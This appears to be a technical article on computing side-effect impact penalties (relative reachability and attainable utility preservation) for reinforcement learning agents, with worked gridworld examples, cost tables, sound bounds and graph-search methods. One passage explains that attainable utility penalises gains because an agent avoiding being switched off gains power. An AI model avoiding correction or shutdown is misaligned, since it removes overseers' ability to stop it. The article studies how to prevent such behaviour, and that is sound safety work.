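# Computing impact penalties at scale: reachability for every target state and optimal values for every auxiliary reward

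## What the two penalties require to be computed

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far an action changes what the agent can still achieve. Impact penalties are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path. The designer could add a specific penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so an impact penalty uses one general measure instead.

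Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an action for making states of the world harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise it for changing how well the agent could do under a set of auxiliary reward functions, and call this attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Both definitions are short, but computing relative reachability requires solving a separate optimal-control problem for every state of the world, and computing AUP requires solving one for every auxiliary reward. Solving these problems takes most of the computation.

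### The model and the baseline

Both penalties assume a Markov decision process with a set S of states, a set A of actions, and probabilities p(z | x, a) of moving to state z after taking action a in state x. A reward function assigns a number to each state or state-action pair. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal value function V(x) of a reward function is the highest expected discounted total reward that any policy can collect starting from x. The optimal Q-function Q(x, a) is the highest such total when the first action is a.

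One of the actions must amount to doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues give this "no-op" the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. It supplies the baseline state, which the penalty compares with the current state. The baseline may be the state in which the agent started, the state that would now hold had the agent never acted, or the state that would hold had it done nothing instead of its latest action. The choice strongly affects behaviour. In one of their test worlds, an agent with the starting-state baseline takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it, because eating the sushi would change the starting state. With the never-acted baseline, an agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back to be smashed. In both cases the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*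 (2026) puts it, and not a standard of good performance.

The choice of baseline has less effect on the amount of computation. It determines which two states the penalty compares at a given moment, but the agent may reach any state, so it needs values for all of them. Accounting for delayed effects requires no additional values either. Both methods simulate the agent doing nothing for some further steps from each of the two states, then compare the later states using the same set of values.

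### Relative reachability, worked on two vases

The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ^N counts as 0 if it never arrives. So R is 1 when x and y are the same state, γ^n when the best route takes exactly n steps, and 0 when there is no route. Setting γ to 1 turns R into the highest probability of ever arriving. The values obey a recursion:

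R(y; y) = 1, and for x ≠ y, R(x; y) = γ · max over a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) R(z; y).

The target y is the same on both sides of the equation, so the values for one target don't depend on the values for any other. Each target therefore has its own system of equations to solve, and how long that takes depends on the model.

Write c for the current state and b for the baseline. Relative reachability is the average loss over all targets:

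d(c; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0).

The agent's reward at each step falls by this number times a constant that the designer picks.

Krakovna and colleagues include an example small enough to compute by hand. A room holds two vases, and the agent can break either or leave them alone. The four states are both vases intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. There are sixteen reachability values, one for each pairing of a starting state with a target state. With γ = 1, each value is 1 if the agent can get from the starting state to the target state and 0 if it cannot.

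| From \ to | Both intact | First broken | Second broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent breaks the first vase when it could have done nothing. The baseline is the first row and the current state is the second. The agent can no longer reach "both intact" or "second broken", but it can still reach the other two states, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1/2. If it had broken both vases, the penalty would be 3/4, from the first and last rows. The simpler measure 1 − R(c; b), which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking both.

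If the baseline is instead the state with only the second vase broken, the penalty for being in the state with only the first broken is 1/4. The agent can no longer reach one state and can now reach another, but the gain doesn't reduce the penalty because the formula sets negative differences to zero. When both vases are intact in the baseline and γ is below 1, the penalty for breaking the first vase becomes (1 + γ)/4, or 0.4975 at γ = 0.99.

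Any single penalty uses two rows of the table. But an agent that is still choosing what to do may need any two.

### Attainable utility, and when it contains reachability

AUP starts from a finite set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that nobody asks the agent to maximise. Let Q_i be the optimal Q-function of the i-th. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|.

Turner and colleagues divide this by the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op) to cancel the units of the auxiliary rewards, then multiply by a constant. They count gains as well as losses so that the penalty discourages the agent from avoiding correction. An agent that avoids being switched off becomes more able to pursue nearly everything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Because a Q-value averages over the random outcomes of an action, the comparison with doing nothing does not require sampling a baseline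 state.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write both penalties as Σ_r w_r · f(V_r(b) − V_r(c)), a weighted sum over a set of reward functions r, where f is applied to the change in optimal value for each r. Relative reachability uses one reward function for each state y, which gives a reward of 1 in y and 0 elsewhere. Each weight is 1/|S|, and f sets negative changes to 0. For AUP, the designer chooses the reward functions, and f takes the absolute value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) accordingly describes AUP as a generalisation of relative reachability.

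That is right under a condition which Krakovna and colleagues spell out: the agent must not be able to visit the rewarded state again later in the same episode. To see why, split the total reward for y at the moment of first arrival. It is the discount for getting there times whatever the agent can collect from then on, so

V_y(x) = R(x; y) · V_y(y).

If the episode ends on arrival, V_y(y) is 1 and the value is exactly the reachability. If the agent can sit in y for ever, V_y(y) is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If it can only come back every second step, the factor is about 50. Plain indicator rewards would thus weight each state by how long the agent can linger there, which is no part of the definition of relative reachability. (In the two-vase room every state can last for ever, so the factor is the same throughout and merely rescales the penalty.)

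Two remedies are in use. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, make the goal state terminal, which gives the value E[γ^N] directly. When Turner and colleagues compare relative reachability with their own method, they clip the Q-values of the indicator rewards to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping reproduces R if it is applied inside every update, because the target's value then stays at 1 and the recursion above gives the correct values for the other states. Clipping only the finished values would not reproduce R. With their γ of 0.996, a state that the agent can hold forever is worth 250 on arrival, so every starting point within a thousand steps of it would be clipped to 1.

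Even with the right rewards, matching relative reachability requires replacing the absolute value with the positive part. In the vase example at γ = 0.99, the absolute version gives 0.5025 and relative reachability gives 0.4975, because breaking the first vase also brings the agent a step closer to the state with both broken, and the absolute value counts that gain in reachability.

### How many numbers

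Relative reachability needs a value for every ordered pair of states, |S|² in all. AUP needs one for every combination of auxiliary reward, state and action, or |R| · |S| · |A|, where |R| is the number of rewards. Turner and colleagues use 30 auxiliary rewards by default, and their gridworlds have 5 actions. An agent and one box can be arranged on a ten-by-ten grid in 9,900 ways, each a separate state. A second, distinguishable box raises the number to 970,200.

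| | 10,000 states | 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, numbers stored | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same at 8 bytes each | 800 megabytes | 8 terabytes |
| AUP with 30 rewards and 5 actions, numbers stored | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| The same at 8 bytes each | 12 megabytes | 1.2 gigabytes |

Below 150 states, the reachability table is the smaller of the two. Above that, it is larger by a factor of |S|/150, which is about 67 in the middle column and 6,700 in the last. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Turner and colleagues cite its |S|² pairs as a drawback and expect AUP to scale more smoothly.

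The comparison slightly favours AUP because its designer chose to stop at 30 value functions; AUP's formula doesn't make each one easier to compute. With an indicator reward for every state, AUP would store 5|S|² numbers, five times as many as the reachability table. Relative reachability can also use fewer targets by averaging over a set of representative states, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. These counts don't show how leaving out targets or rewards would affect the agent's behaviour.

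Storage is also an easier problem than computation. Given an explicit model, a program can solve for one target, add that target's loss to a running total for each relevant comparison, and discard the values. A million values at 8 bytes each occupy only 8 megabytes, but the program must still solve a million control problems.

### Soundness

A roughly correct value is useful to a learning agent but is not enough for a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification relative to the model. An impact penalty could serve as such a specification, for instance "take no action whose penalty exceeds 0.05". Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy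 it completely and has nothing further to optimise. Relative reachability meets this requirement because it lies between 0 and 1, and an agent that does nothing scores 0 against either of the do-nothing baselines.

The verifier must then establish that the true penalty is no greater than the number it reports. A bound is sound if it lies on its stated side of the true value at every state it is claimed for. The program specification in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) requires that lower output ≤ true reachability probability ≤ upper output at every state of the model, but not that the two outputs be close. Some of the literature uses the word more strictly; *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) equates "sound" with correct to within a chosen error ε.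 The weaker sense is the useful one for penalties, since a bound must be true to clear an action but need not be narrow.

Ordinary methods do not deliver this by default. The standard algorithm, value iteration, starts the target at 1 and all other states at 0, applies the recursion again and again, and stops when the numbers have almost ceased to change. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, run it without discounting on a model of five states, with instructions to stop once no value moves by 0.05 or more. It stops after four rounds and reports 0.42 for a state whose true value is 0.5. The error of 0.08 is larger than the stopping threshold, and they point out that the threshold has in general no formal relation to the error at all. (Discounting helps here: the remaining error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change. At γ = 0.99 that is still 99 times.)

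Each of those numbers is a sound lower bound, because value iteration from zero approaches the true value from below. But a penalty is a difference, and the difference between two lower bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. In the same model, the agent can step from the state just mentioned to a neighbour whose value, 0.4, the algorithm has already found exactly. With the first state as baseline, the true loss for this target is 0.10 and the computed loss is 0.02. A verifier with a limit of 0.05 would accept the step, even though the true loss is twice the limit. Learned estimates are worse still, because they can be too high as well as too low.

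Software that implements a sound algorithm can still return wrong results. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists four causes of errors in verification software: programming bugs, algorithms or shortcuts with unnoticed unsoundness, floating-point rounding, and faults in third-party libraries. Testing is a weak defence. Kohlen and colleagues mention an omission in the published pseudocode for a sound method that shows up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. To guard against rounding errors, they use the processor's directed rounding modes, so that every lower bound is rounded down and every upper bound is rounded up.

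### An interval for the penalty

With bounds on both sides, the penalty acquires bounds too. Take one target y, and suppose L(x) ≤ R(x; y) ≤ U(x) at every state x. The difference R(b; y) − R(c; y) is greatest when the baseline's value is as high, and the current state's as low, as the bounds permit. It is therefore at most U(b) − L(c), and by the same reasoning at least L(b) − U(c). Replacing negative numbers by zero never reverses an inequality, so

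max(L(b) − U(c), 0) ≤ loss for y ≤ max(U(b) − L(c), 0).

Averaging the left endpoints over all targets gives a sound lower bound on relative reachability, and averaging the right endpoints gives a sound upper bound.

On the same model from Hartmanns and Kaminski, their improved method, which guesses upper bounds and then proves them, ends with the first state's value between 0.479 and 0.520 and its neighbour's between 0.40 and 0.45, rounded outwards. The rule therefore puts the loss between 0.029 and 0.120, a range that contains the true loss of 0.10. A verifier with a limit of 0.05 would need tighter bounds to decide whether the step is within the limit. If the limit were 0.15, it could approve the step immediately.

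For AUP, the bounds must also account for the absolute value. Let L and U now be lower and upper bounds on Q_i. The signed change in Q_i then lies between d₁ = L(s, a) − U(s, no-op) and d₂ = U(s, a) − L(s, no-op), so its absolute value is at least max(d₁, −d₂, 0) and at most max(d₂, −d₁). Summing these bounds over the auxiliary rewards bounds the unscaled penalty. Dividing the upper bound by a positive lower bound on the scale gives an upper bound on the scaled penalty.

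Errors accumulate differently in the two penalties. If every interval for R has width w, the interval for relative reachability has width at most 2w however many states there are, because the formula is an average. The unscaled AUP penalty is a sum, so its error can grow with the number of auxiliary rewards, |R|. Turner and colleagues show that errors below ε/(2|R|) in every Q-value keep the penalty's error below ε. With 30 rewards and ε = 0.1, the Q-values must be accurate to about 0.0017, on a scale that runs up to 250 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.996. They use the inequality to prove that the penalty converges as learning goes on, but it gives no bound when learning stops, because the size of the Q-value errors is then unknown.

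When the current state and the baseline are the same state, the loss is exactly zero, but the rule gives an upper end of U − L because it treats one unknown number as two. Doing nothing would then fail the check under a strict limit, so a program has to test for identical states before it subtracts. It also has to store two tables instead of the one needed for a point estimate. For relative reachability at a million states, the two tables take up 16 terabytes.

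## Relative reachability in small gridworlds: a value for every pair of states

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds small enough that their program could store a table with a reachability value for every pair of states. The program filled in the table while the agent explored, using only the transitions the agent had seen so far.

In a small example, a corridor of five cells contains an agent and, somewhere to its right, a box. The agent can step left, step right or stay. If it steps right into the box, it pushes the box one cell to the right, unless the box is against the end wall. It can't pull the box or climb over it, so every push is irreversible. In state (a, b), the agent is in cell a and the box is in cell b. There are ten states, and the agent starts in (1, 2).

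### The shortest-path update

The table starts with R(x; y) = 1 where x and y are the same state and 0 everywhere else. Now suppose the agent moves from s to s′. Every state x from which it can reach s has gained a route, through s′, to every state y that it can reach from s′. For each such pair, the program makes a shortest-path update:

R(x; y) ← max(R(x; y), R(x; s) · γ · R(s′; y)).

Each value is γ raised to a number of steps, so multiplying the three factors adds the lengths of the route's three legs. Taking the maximum keeps the shorter route.

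Suppose the agent in the corridor steps right twice, left twice and then right twice again. The first two steps push the box to cell 4, and the rest only move the agent. The last step takes it from (2, 4) to (3, 4). Before that step, the agent has found routes to (2, 4) from five states and routes from (3, 4) to three, counting each state as reachable from itself. The program therefore checks 5 × 3 = 15 pairs and changes two of them. The value from (2, 4) to (3, 4) becomes γ, and the value from (1, 4) to (3, 4) becomes γ².

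A single transition can affect far more pairs than this. Suppose 9,900 states, the number for an agent and one box in a ten-by-ten room, formed a one-way loop. The transition that closed the loop would make every state reachable from every other. The program would check 98 million pairs and give 49 million of them a positive value for the first time. This check is needed only for new transitions, because repeating a known move cannot shorten any route. But with five actions there could be 49,500 different transitions, and checking every pair for each one would take nearly 5 trillion checks.

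The update also assumes that the world is deterministic. Suppose a jump succeeds one time in ten and otherwise drops the agent into a pit with no exit. At γ = 0.99, the true reachability of the far side is 0.099, but after one successful jump the table would contain 0.99.

### Why the table does not bound the penalty

In a deterministic world, each entry in the table is a lower bound on reachability. Every route in the table consists of moves the agent has made, so the route exists, but there may be a shorter one the agent hasn't found yet. The difference between two entries, however, can be too low or too high.

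The corridor shows both errors after just four moves: right, right, left, left. Take γ = 1 and compare each move with staying put.

- The second move pushed the box from cell 3 to cell 4. The agent can no longer reach either of the two states with the box in cell 3, so the true penalty is 2/10. But the agent never stepped left while the box was in cell 3, so the table contains no route from (2, 3) to (1, 3). The computed penalty is 1/10.
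- The third move was a step left, from (3, 4) to (2, 4). The agent could undo it by stepping right, so the true penalty is 0. It has not yet done so, and the table contains no route back. The computed penalty is again 1/10.

An irreversible push and a harmless step thus receive the same penalty. More exploration would correct both values, but the agent acts while it explores. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues acknowledge in the first version of *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018) that an agent would receive no penalty for making states unreachable if it is not yet aware of them, so side effects would still happen during training.

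They do not compute upper bounds, but a program could do so by keeping a list of the actions that the agent has not tried in each state. Let k be the number of steps from x to the nearest state with an untried action. Any undiscovered route from x must use an untried action, so it has at least k + 1 steps, and

R(x; y) ≤ max(table entry, γ^(k+1)).

Given upper and lower bounds on reachability, the interval rule from the previous section gives bounds on the penalty. These would be loose for most of training, because at γ = 1 the upper bound on reachability is 1 wherever the agent can still reach an untried action. Once no untried action can be reached from x, the upper and lower bounds coincide, and every reachability value from x is exact.

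### Rollouts and a second table

The stepwise baseline compares the current state with the one that would have followed had the agent done nothing in its latest step. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge two steps later. Right after this action, the vase is intact in both states, so a direct comparison largely misses the damage. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase too.

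The remedy is to simulate further inaction from each of the two states, which Krakovna and colleagues call an inaction rollout. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compare the two rollouts at one later step, which is simpler but misses any effect that comes after that step. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all later steps. If I(s) is the state that follows s when the agent does nothing, and I^k(s) is the state after k such steps, the rollout value of s for target y is

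RV_y(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_{k≥0} γ^k R(I^k(s); y).

The penalty then uses RV in place of R. The γ in this formula is the rollout's discount, which must stay below 1 even when the reachability values are undiscounted.

A recursion avoids adding up the whole series for every state. Separating the first term from the rest gives

RV_y(s) = (1 − γ) R(s; y) + γ · (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥0} γ^k R(I^k(I(s)); y) = (1 − γ) R(s; y) + γ RV_y(I(s)).

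The paper prints a different recursion, (1 − γ)(R(s; y) + γ RV_y(I(s))), which multiplies the later terms by an extra factor of 1 − γ at every step. This appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the definition a few lines above it. The slip would only rescale the penalty in a world where nothing moves by itself, but it would matter a great deal with a conveyor belt. In the example of the vase that breaks after two steps, suppose the target state has the vase safely off the belt, the rollout uses γ = 0.99, and reachability is undiscounted. If the agent had left the vase alone, the target would have stayed reachable throughout, so its rollout value by the definition is 1. With the vase on the belt, the agent could rescue it at the first two steps of the rollout but not afterwards, so the value is 0.01 + 0.0099 = 0.0199. The loss is therefore 0.98 by the definition but about one millionth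 by the printed recursion, which would give the agent almost no penalty for breaking the vase.

Rollout values need a second table as large as the first, with an entry for every state and every target. Filling it takes little computation once the reachability values are known, because each state has only one successor under inaction and each entry takes a constant amount of work. If nothing changes unless the agent acts, then I(s) = s, so the two tables are identical and the second is unnecessary. Computing rollout values also requires predicting the result of inaction. Krakovna and colleagues use a perfect simulator for this, so only part of their computation relies on the agent's experience.

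### The experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained a tabular Q-learning agent, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every state and action. In each run of 10,000 episodes, the agent began by acting at random, did so gradually less often over the first 9,000 episodes, and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. The experiments compared three baselines and three measures of impact: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, the simpler measure 1 − R(c; b).

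For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. Performance is a score that the agent never observes and that reflects what the designer wants, including avoiding side effects. The results therefore show how well each penalty can do at the best of these weights. A designer without this score would need another way to choose the weight.

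The Box environment separates the measures most clearly. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per move. On the shortest path, the agent pushes a box into a corner, where it stays permanently, while on a slightly longer path it pushes the box sideways to a spot where it can still move it. The results below are scaled so that the corner path scores 0 and the longer path scores 1.

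| Penalty | Score in Box, for every baseline |
|---|---|
| None (no baseline needed) | 0 |
| Unreachability | 0 |
| Relative reachability | near 1 |
| Attainable utility | near 1 |

The unreachability penalty fails because no push is fully reversible. The agent can push the box back to where it was, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the original arrangement. The penalty therefore takes its maximum value of 1 whichever way the agent pushes the box, which leaves the agent no reason to avoid the shorter path. The relative reachability penalty is larger when the box goes into the corner, because it also counts all the other box positions that the agent can no longer reach.

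The first version of the paper gives the same result in raw points. The longer path scores 43, while the corner path earns 45 but loses 10 for the box, leaving 35. Krakovna and colleagues found that relative reachability scored 43 for weights between 0.05 and 2, so the result doesn't depend on a finely tuned weight. They computed the penalties in that version with full knowledge of the environment, so it doesn't depend on a table learned from experience either.

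In the other environments, the baseline made more difference than the measure. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world with the never-acted baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability did not lead the agent to put the vase back on the belt, because taking it off is reversible and incurred no penalty. With the stepwise baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds. Krakovna and colleagues could not test their recursive rollouts in a fourth world, which has an off switch, because that world is not deterministic.

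All of these worlds are tiny. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, contrast the dozens of states in such gridworlds with the billions in SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life. A world with a billion states has 10^18 pairs. Krakovna and colleagues consider the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds, both because there are too many pairs and because it requires a simulator. They suggest averaging over a set of representative states instead, which the agent could find by learning policies that each lead to a different state.

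If a program draws the representative target states uniformly at random and computes their values exactly, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample average, gives a sufficient sample size. With a million states and five actions, there are five million comparisons between taking an action and doing nothing. A sample of 4,145 targets is enough to estimate all five million penalties to within 0.05, with 99 per cent confidence. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The guarantee does not apply to an average over states that the agent happens to have learned to reach, because those states are not a random sample.

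### Searching a known graph

If the program already has an explicit model, it can fill the table with less computation than the update from experience requires. A deterministic model is a directed graph, with one node per state and one edge per transition, and reachability is γ raised to the length of the shortest path. A breadth-first search that runs backwards from a target finds all the states one step away, then those two steps away, and so on, following each transition at most once. In the corridor, a search from the target (1, 4) gives the following values.

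| Starting state | Steps to (1, 4) | Reachability at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 1 | 0.9900 |
| (3, 4) | 2 | 0.9801 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 0.9703 |
| (1, 3) or (1, 2) | 4 | 0.9606 |
| Any state with the box in cell 5 | no route | 0 |

Running one such search per target fills the whole table with exact values. For 9,900 states and five actions, this takes at most 588 million steps, while the shortest-path update could take nearly 5 trillion checks.

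Computing a single penalty takes even fewer steps. A forward search from one state finds the distances to all targets at once, so the formula needs only two searches, one from the baseline and one from the current state. In the same room, the two searches take under 120,000 steps in total. This method requires deterministic actions. When actions have random outcomes, the best policies for different targets may differ from the first step onwards, and a forward search for shortest paths no longer gives the right values.

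Without discounting, states can also share entries. A strongly connected component is a set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. All the states in a component can reach exactly the same targets, so the table needs only one entry per pair of components, along with the number of states in each. Zhang, Bonifati and Özsu (2023), in *Indexing Techniques for Graph Reachability Queries*, note that a standard algorithm finds all the components in time proportional to the number of nodes and edges. The corridor has four components, one for each position of the box, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 states, so the table needs 16 entries instead of 100. Pushing the box from cell 2 to cell 3 makes one state unreachable and incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the next two pushes incur penalties of 0.2 and 0.3.

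The saving is much greater in the ten-by-ten room. The states in which the box is away from the walls all form one component, because the agent can walk round the box and push it anywhere. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, and once the box is in a corner, the agent can't move it.

| Position of the box | Components | States in each | States the agent can still reach |
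|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the walls | 1 | 6,336 | 9,900 |
| Against a wall, not in a corner | 4 | 792 | 990 |
| In a corner | 4 | 99 | 99 |

Merging states into components reduces 9,900 states to nine components, and 98 million entries to 81. Pushing the box against a wall incurs a penalty of 0.9, and then pushing it into a corner adds 0.09. The agent can push the box around the middle of the room without penalty, which may or may not be what the designer wants. Discounting would penalise those moves, but it would also rule out merging, because states in the same component are at different distances from a given target. Merging also saves little in a world with a clock, or anything else that only moves one way, because few states recur.

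### Indexes and sketches for larger graphs

Database researchers have worked on reachability in large graphs for four decades. Zhang and colleagues survey 33 techniques for building a reachability index, a data structure for checking whether one node can reach another without storing the answer for every pair. Some indexes are complete and others are partial. Two kinds of partial index can be used to bound undiscounted reachability, by counting each "yes" as 1 and everything else as 0. This gives a lower bound if the index never wrongly reports a route, and an upper bound if it never misses one.

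GRAIL, for example, never misses a route. It numbers the nodes in the order in which a traversal of the graph finishes with them, and gives each node an interval of these numbers such that, if x can reach y, the interval of x contains the interval of y. There is therefore no route from x to y if the interval of x doesn't contain that of y, but there may be no route even if it does. Repeating this with several random traversals rules out more pairs. The size of the index is proportional to the number of nodes, which makes it practical for graphs with millions of them. Some indexes in the survey also allow new edges to be added, which an agent that is still exploring would need. But an upper bound computed from the transitions seen so far may not hold in the real world, because there may be routes that the agent hasn't found.

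Indexes are of limited use for relative reachability because each query covers one pair, while the penalty averages over all targets. Looking up every target takes about as long as a forward search. An index would help more with a few thousand representative states. Most indexes also discard distances. A 2-hop index stores two lists for each node, one of intermediate nodes it can reach and one of intermediate nodes that can reach it. Node x can reach node y if the first list for x and the second list for y share a node. *Simple, Fast, and Scalable Reachability Oracle* (2013) describes this as factorising the table of zeros and ones into two smaller tables, and says that the time to build the original version scales with the cube of the number of nodes, multiplied by the number of reachable pairs. *K-Reach* (2012) points out that such lists lose all information about distance unless the index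 stores it separately, which adds overhead. A plain 2-hop index therefore cannot supply discounted values.

*All-Distances Sketches, Revisited* (Cohen, 2013) describes a method that comes closer to what is needed for the penalty. For every node in a graph, it estimates how many nodes that node can reach, or a sum over those nodes that gives less weight to distant ones. With the weight γ^distance, this sum is the node's total discounted reachability. The method first gives every node a random rank between 0 and 1. It then builds a sketch of each node i, which is a short list of other nodes and their distances from i. The sketch includes node j if fewer than k of the nodes closer to i have a lower rank than j, so nearby nodes are more likely to be listed than distant ones. On average, a sketch has at most k · ln n entries, where n is the number of nodes that i can reach. For k = 51 and n =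 1,000,000, that is about 700 entries. The typical relative error is at most about 1/√(2(k − 1)), or 10 per cent for k = 51, and computing all the sketches takes time nearly proportional to the size of the graph.

Subtracting one total from another would not give relative reachability, because gains would cancel losses. Krakovna and colleagues reject a penalty on lost empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future state, for a similar reason: an agent that destroyed one object and put another in its place might lose no empowerment. But for any two numbers p and q,

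max(p − q, 0) = max(p, q) − q.

Let p be the reachability of a target from the baseline and q its reachability from the current state. Without discounting, the sum of max(p, q) over all targets is the number of states the agent can reach from the baseline, the current state, or both. Marino's *Sketches and Probabilistic Counting* shows how to estimate the size of a union like this by merging two sketches and keeping the lowest ranks. With discounting, the larger of p and q corresponds to the shorter distance, so a merged sketch that keeps the shorter distance for each node can be used to estimate the discounted sum. Two short sketches would then be enough to estimate the penalty for any pair of states.

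The result would be a statistical estimate that could be above or below the true value. Its error depends on how many states the agent can reach, not how many it has lost. If the agent can reach a million states and an action cuts off a thousand of them, a 10 per cent error in one of the counts is a hundred times the loss. Because the sketches share the same random ranks, some of the error cancels in the subtraction, but small effects would still be hard to detect. Reducing the error in each count to 1 per cent would require a k of about 5,000 and lists of up to 69,000 entries.

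NetworKit's *Class ReachableNodes* already does part of this by counting or estimating the nodes reachable from each node of a graph. Nobody seems to have applied reachability indexes or Cohen's sketches to an impact penalty. One likely reason is that both require a complete list of deterministic transitions, which a designer rarely has for an environment large enough to need them.

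## Many targets in one known stochastic model

Breadth-first search gives exact reachability values only if actions have deterministic outcomes. Suppose instead that a designer has an explicit model with 10,000 states, 5 actions in each state and 3 possible successors for each action. The model has 150,000 transition probabilities, and computing relative reachability exactly means solving 10,000 control problems with them. Because every problem uses the same probabilities, they can share the reading of the model, but they can share very little of the arithmetic.

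### The work for one target and for all of them

One sweep of value iteration for a target y updates the value of every state once. In this model, a sweep takes 150,000 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition).

After k sweeps, the value of a state is the best expected discounted chance of reaching y within k steps. A later arrival is worth at most γ^(k+1), so the value is too low by at most that amount. At γ = 0.99, the error falls below 0.01 after 458 sweeps, and each further decimal place takes another 229. At γ = 0.999, getting the error below 0.01 takes about 4,600 sweeps.

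| | 10,000 states | 1,000,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds in one sweep | 150,000 | 15 million |
| One target, 460 sweeps | 69 million | 6.9 billion |
| All targets | 690 billion | 6.9 quadrillion |
| Time for all targets at a billion per second | 11.5 minutes | 80 days |

A designer who knows the starting state may be able to shrink the model first. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, look for states that the agent can't reach from the start whatever it does, and remove them before solving. This helps relative reachability twice over, because a removed state disappears both as a starting point and as a target. Removing half the states removes three quarters of the work. (The program should still divide by the original number of states, or the penalty will change scale.)

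A better solver can also reduce the time per target. *Inside madupite* (Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that alternates between choosing the best action in each state and approximately solving the linear equations for the resulting policy. With GMRES, a standard method for large linear systems, the running time hardly changed as γ approached 1, while a version based on value-iteration steps became very slow. The program stops when another sweep would change no value by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ and γ = 0.99, no value can be wrong by more than 10⁻⁶, apart from rounding errors. But the program solves for only one reward function at a time.

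### Why one inverse is enough for a fixed policy

If the agent always followed the same policy, a single matrix would contain the answers for all targets. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, and let

G = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The entry G(x, y) is the expected discounted number of visits to y, starting from x. As with the indicator rewards in the first section, this equals the discounted chance of arriving multiplied by the value at y itself, so the discounted chance of arriving is

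G(x, y) / G(y, y).

One inverse therefore gives all 100 million values for the 10,000-state model. Computing it by standard elimination takes about a trillion multiply-adds, more than the 690 billion in the table above. However, it gives many correct digits instead of two, the work doesn't grow as γ approaches 1, and computers do this kind of regular arithmetic very fast. Solving the linear equations from scratch for each target would take over 3,000 times as much work.

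Relative reachability uses the best policy for each target, and these policies differ. Suppose the agent is at a junction J between two permanent states, A and B. Going left leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2, and going right does the reverse. With γ = 0.99, the policy "go left" gives G(J, A) = 79.2, G(J, B) = 19.8 and G(A, A) = G(B, B) = 100, so its values are 0.792 for A and 0.198 for B. The optimal value is 0.792 for each target. No single policy can achieve both optimal values, because the agent ends up in only one of the two states and the values under any one policy add up to at most 0.99.

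The obstacle is the maximum over actions in each update. Once the policy for a target is fixed, the remaining equations are linear, but their matrix depends on that policy. The matrices for two policies differ only in the rows for states where the policies choose different actions. If there are few such states, a program can compute one inverse from the other with little computation. In a gridworld there are usually many, since the best direction depends on where the target is.

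Allowing a separate policy for each target keeps the problem manageable. In *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2025) study weighted sums of reachability probabilities. If each probability has its own policy, their algorithm optimises each one separately. If several probabilities share a policy and a starting state, the algorithm has to track which target sets the agent has already visited, which can multiply the number of states by 2^k for k target sets. With 20 target sets, a model of 10,000 states could grow to about 10 billion.

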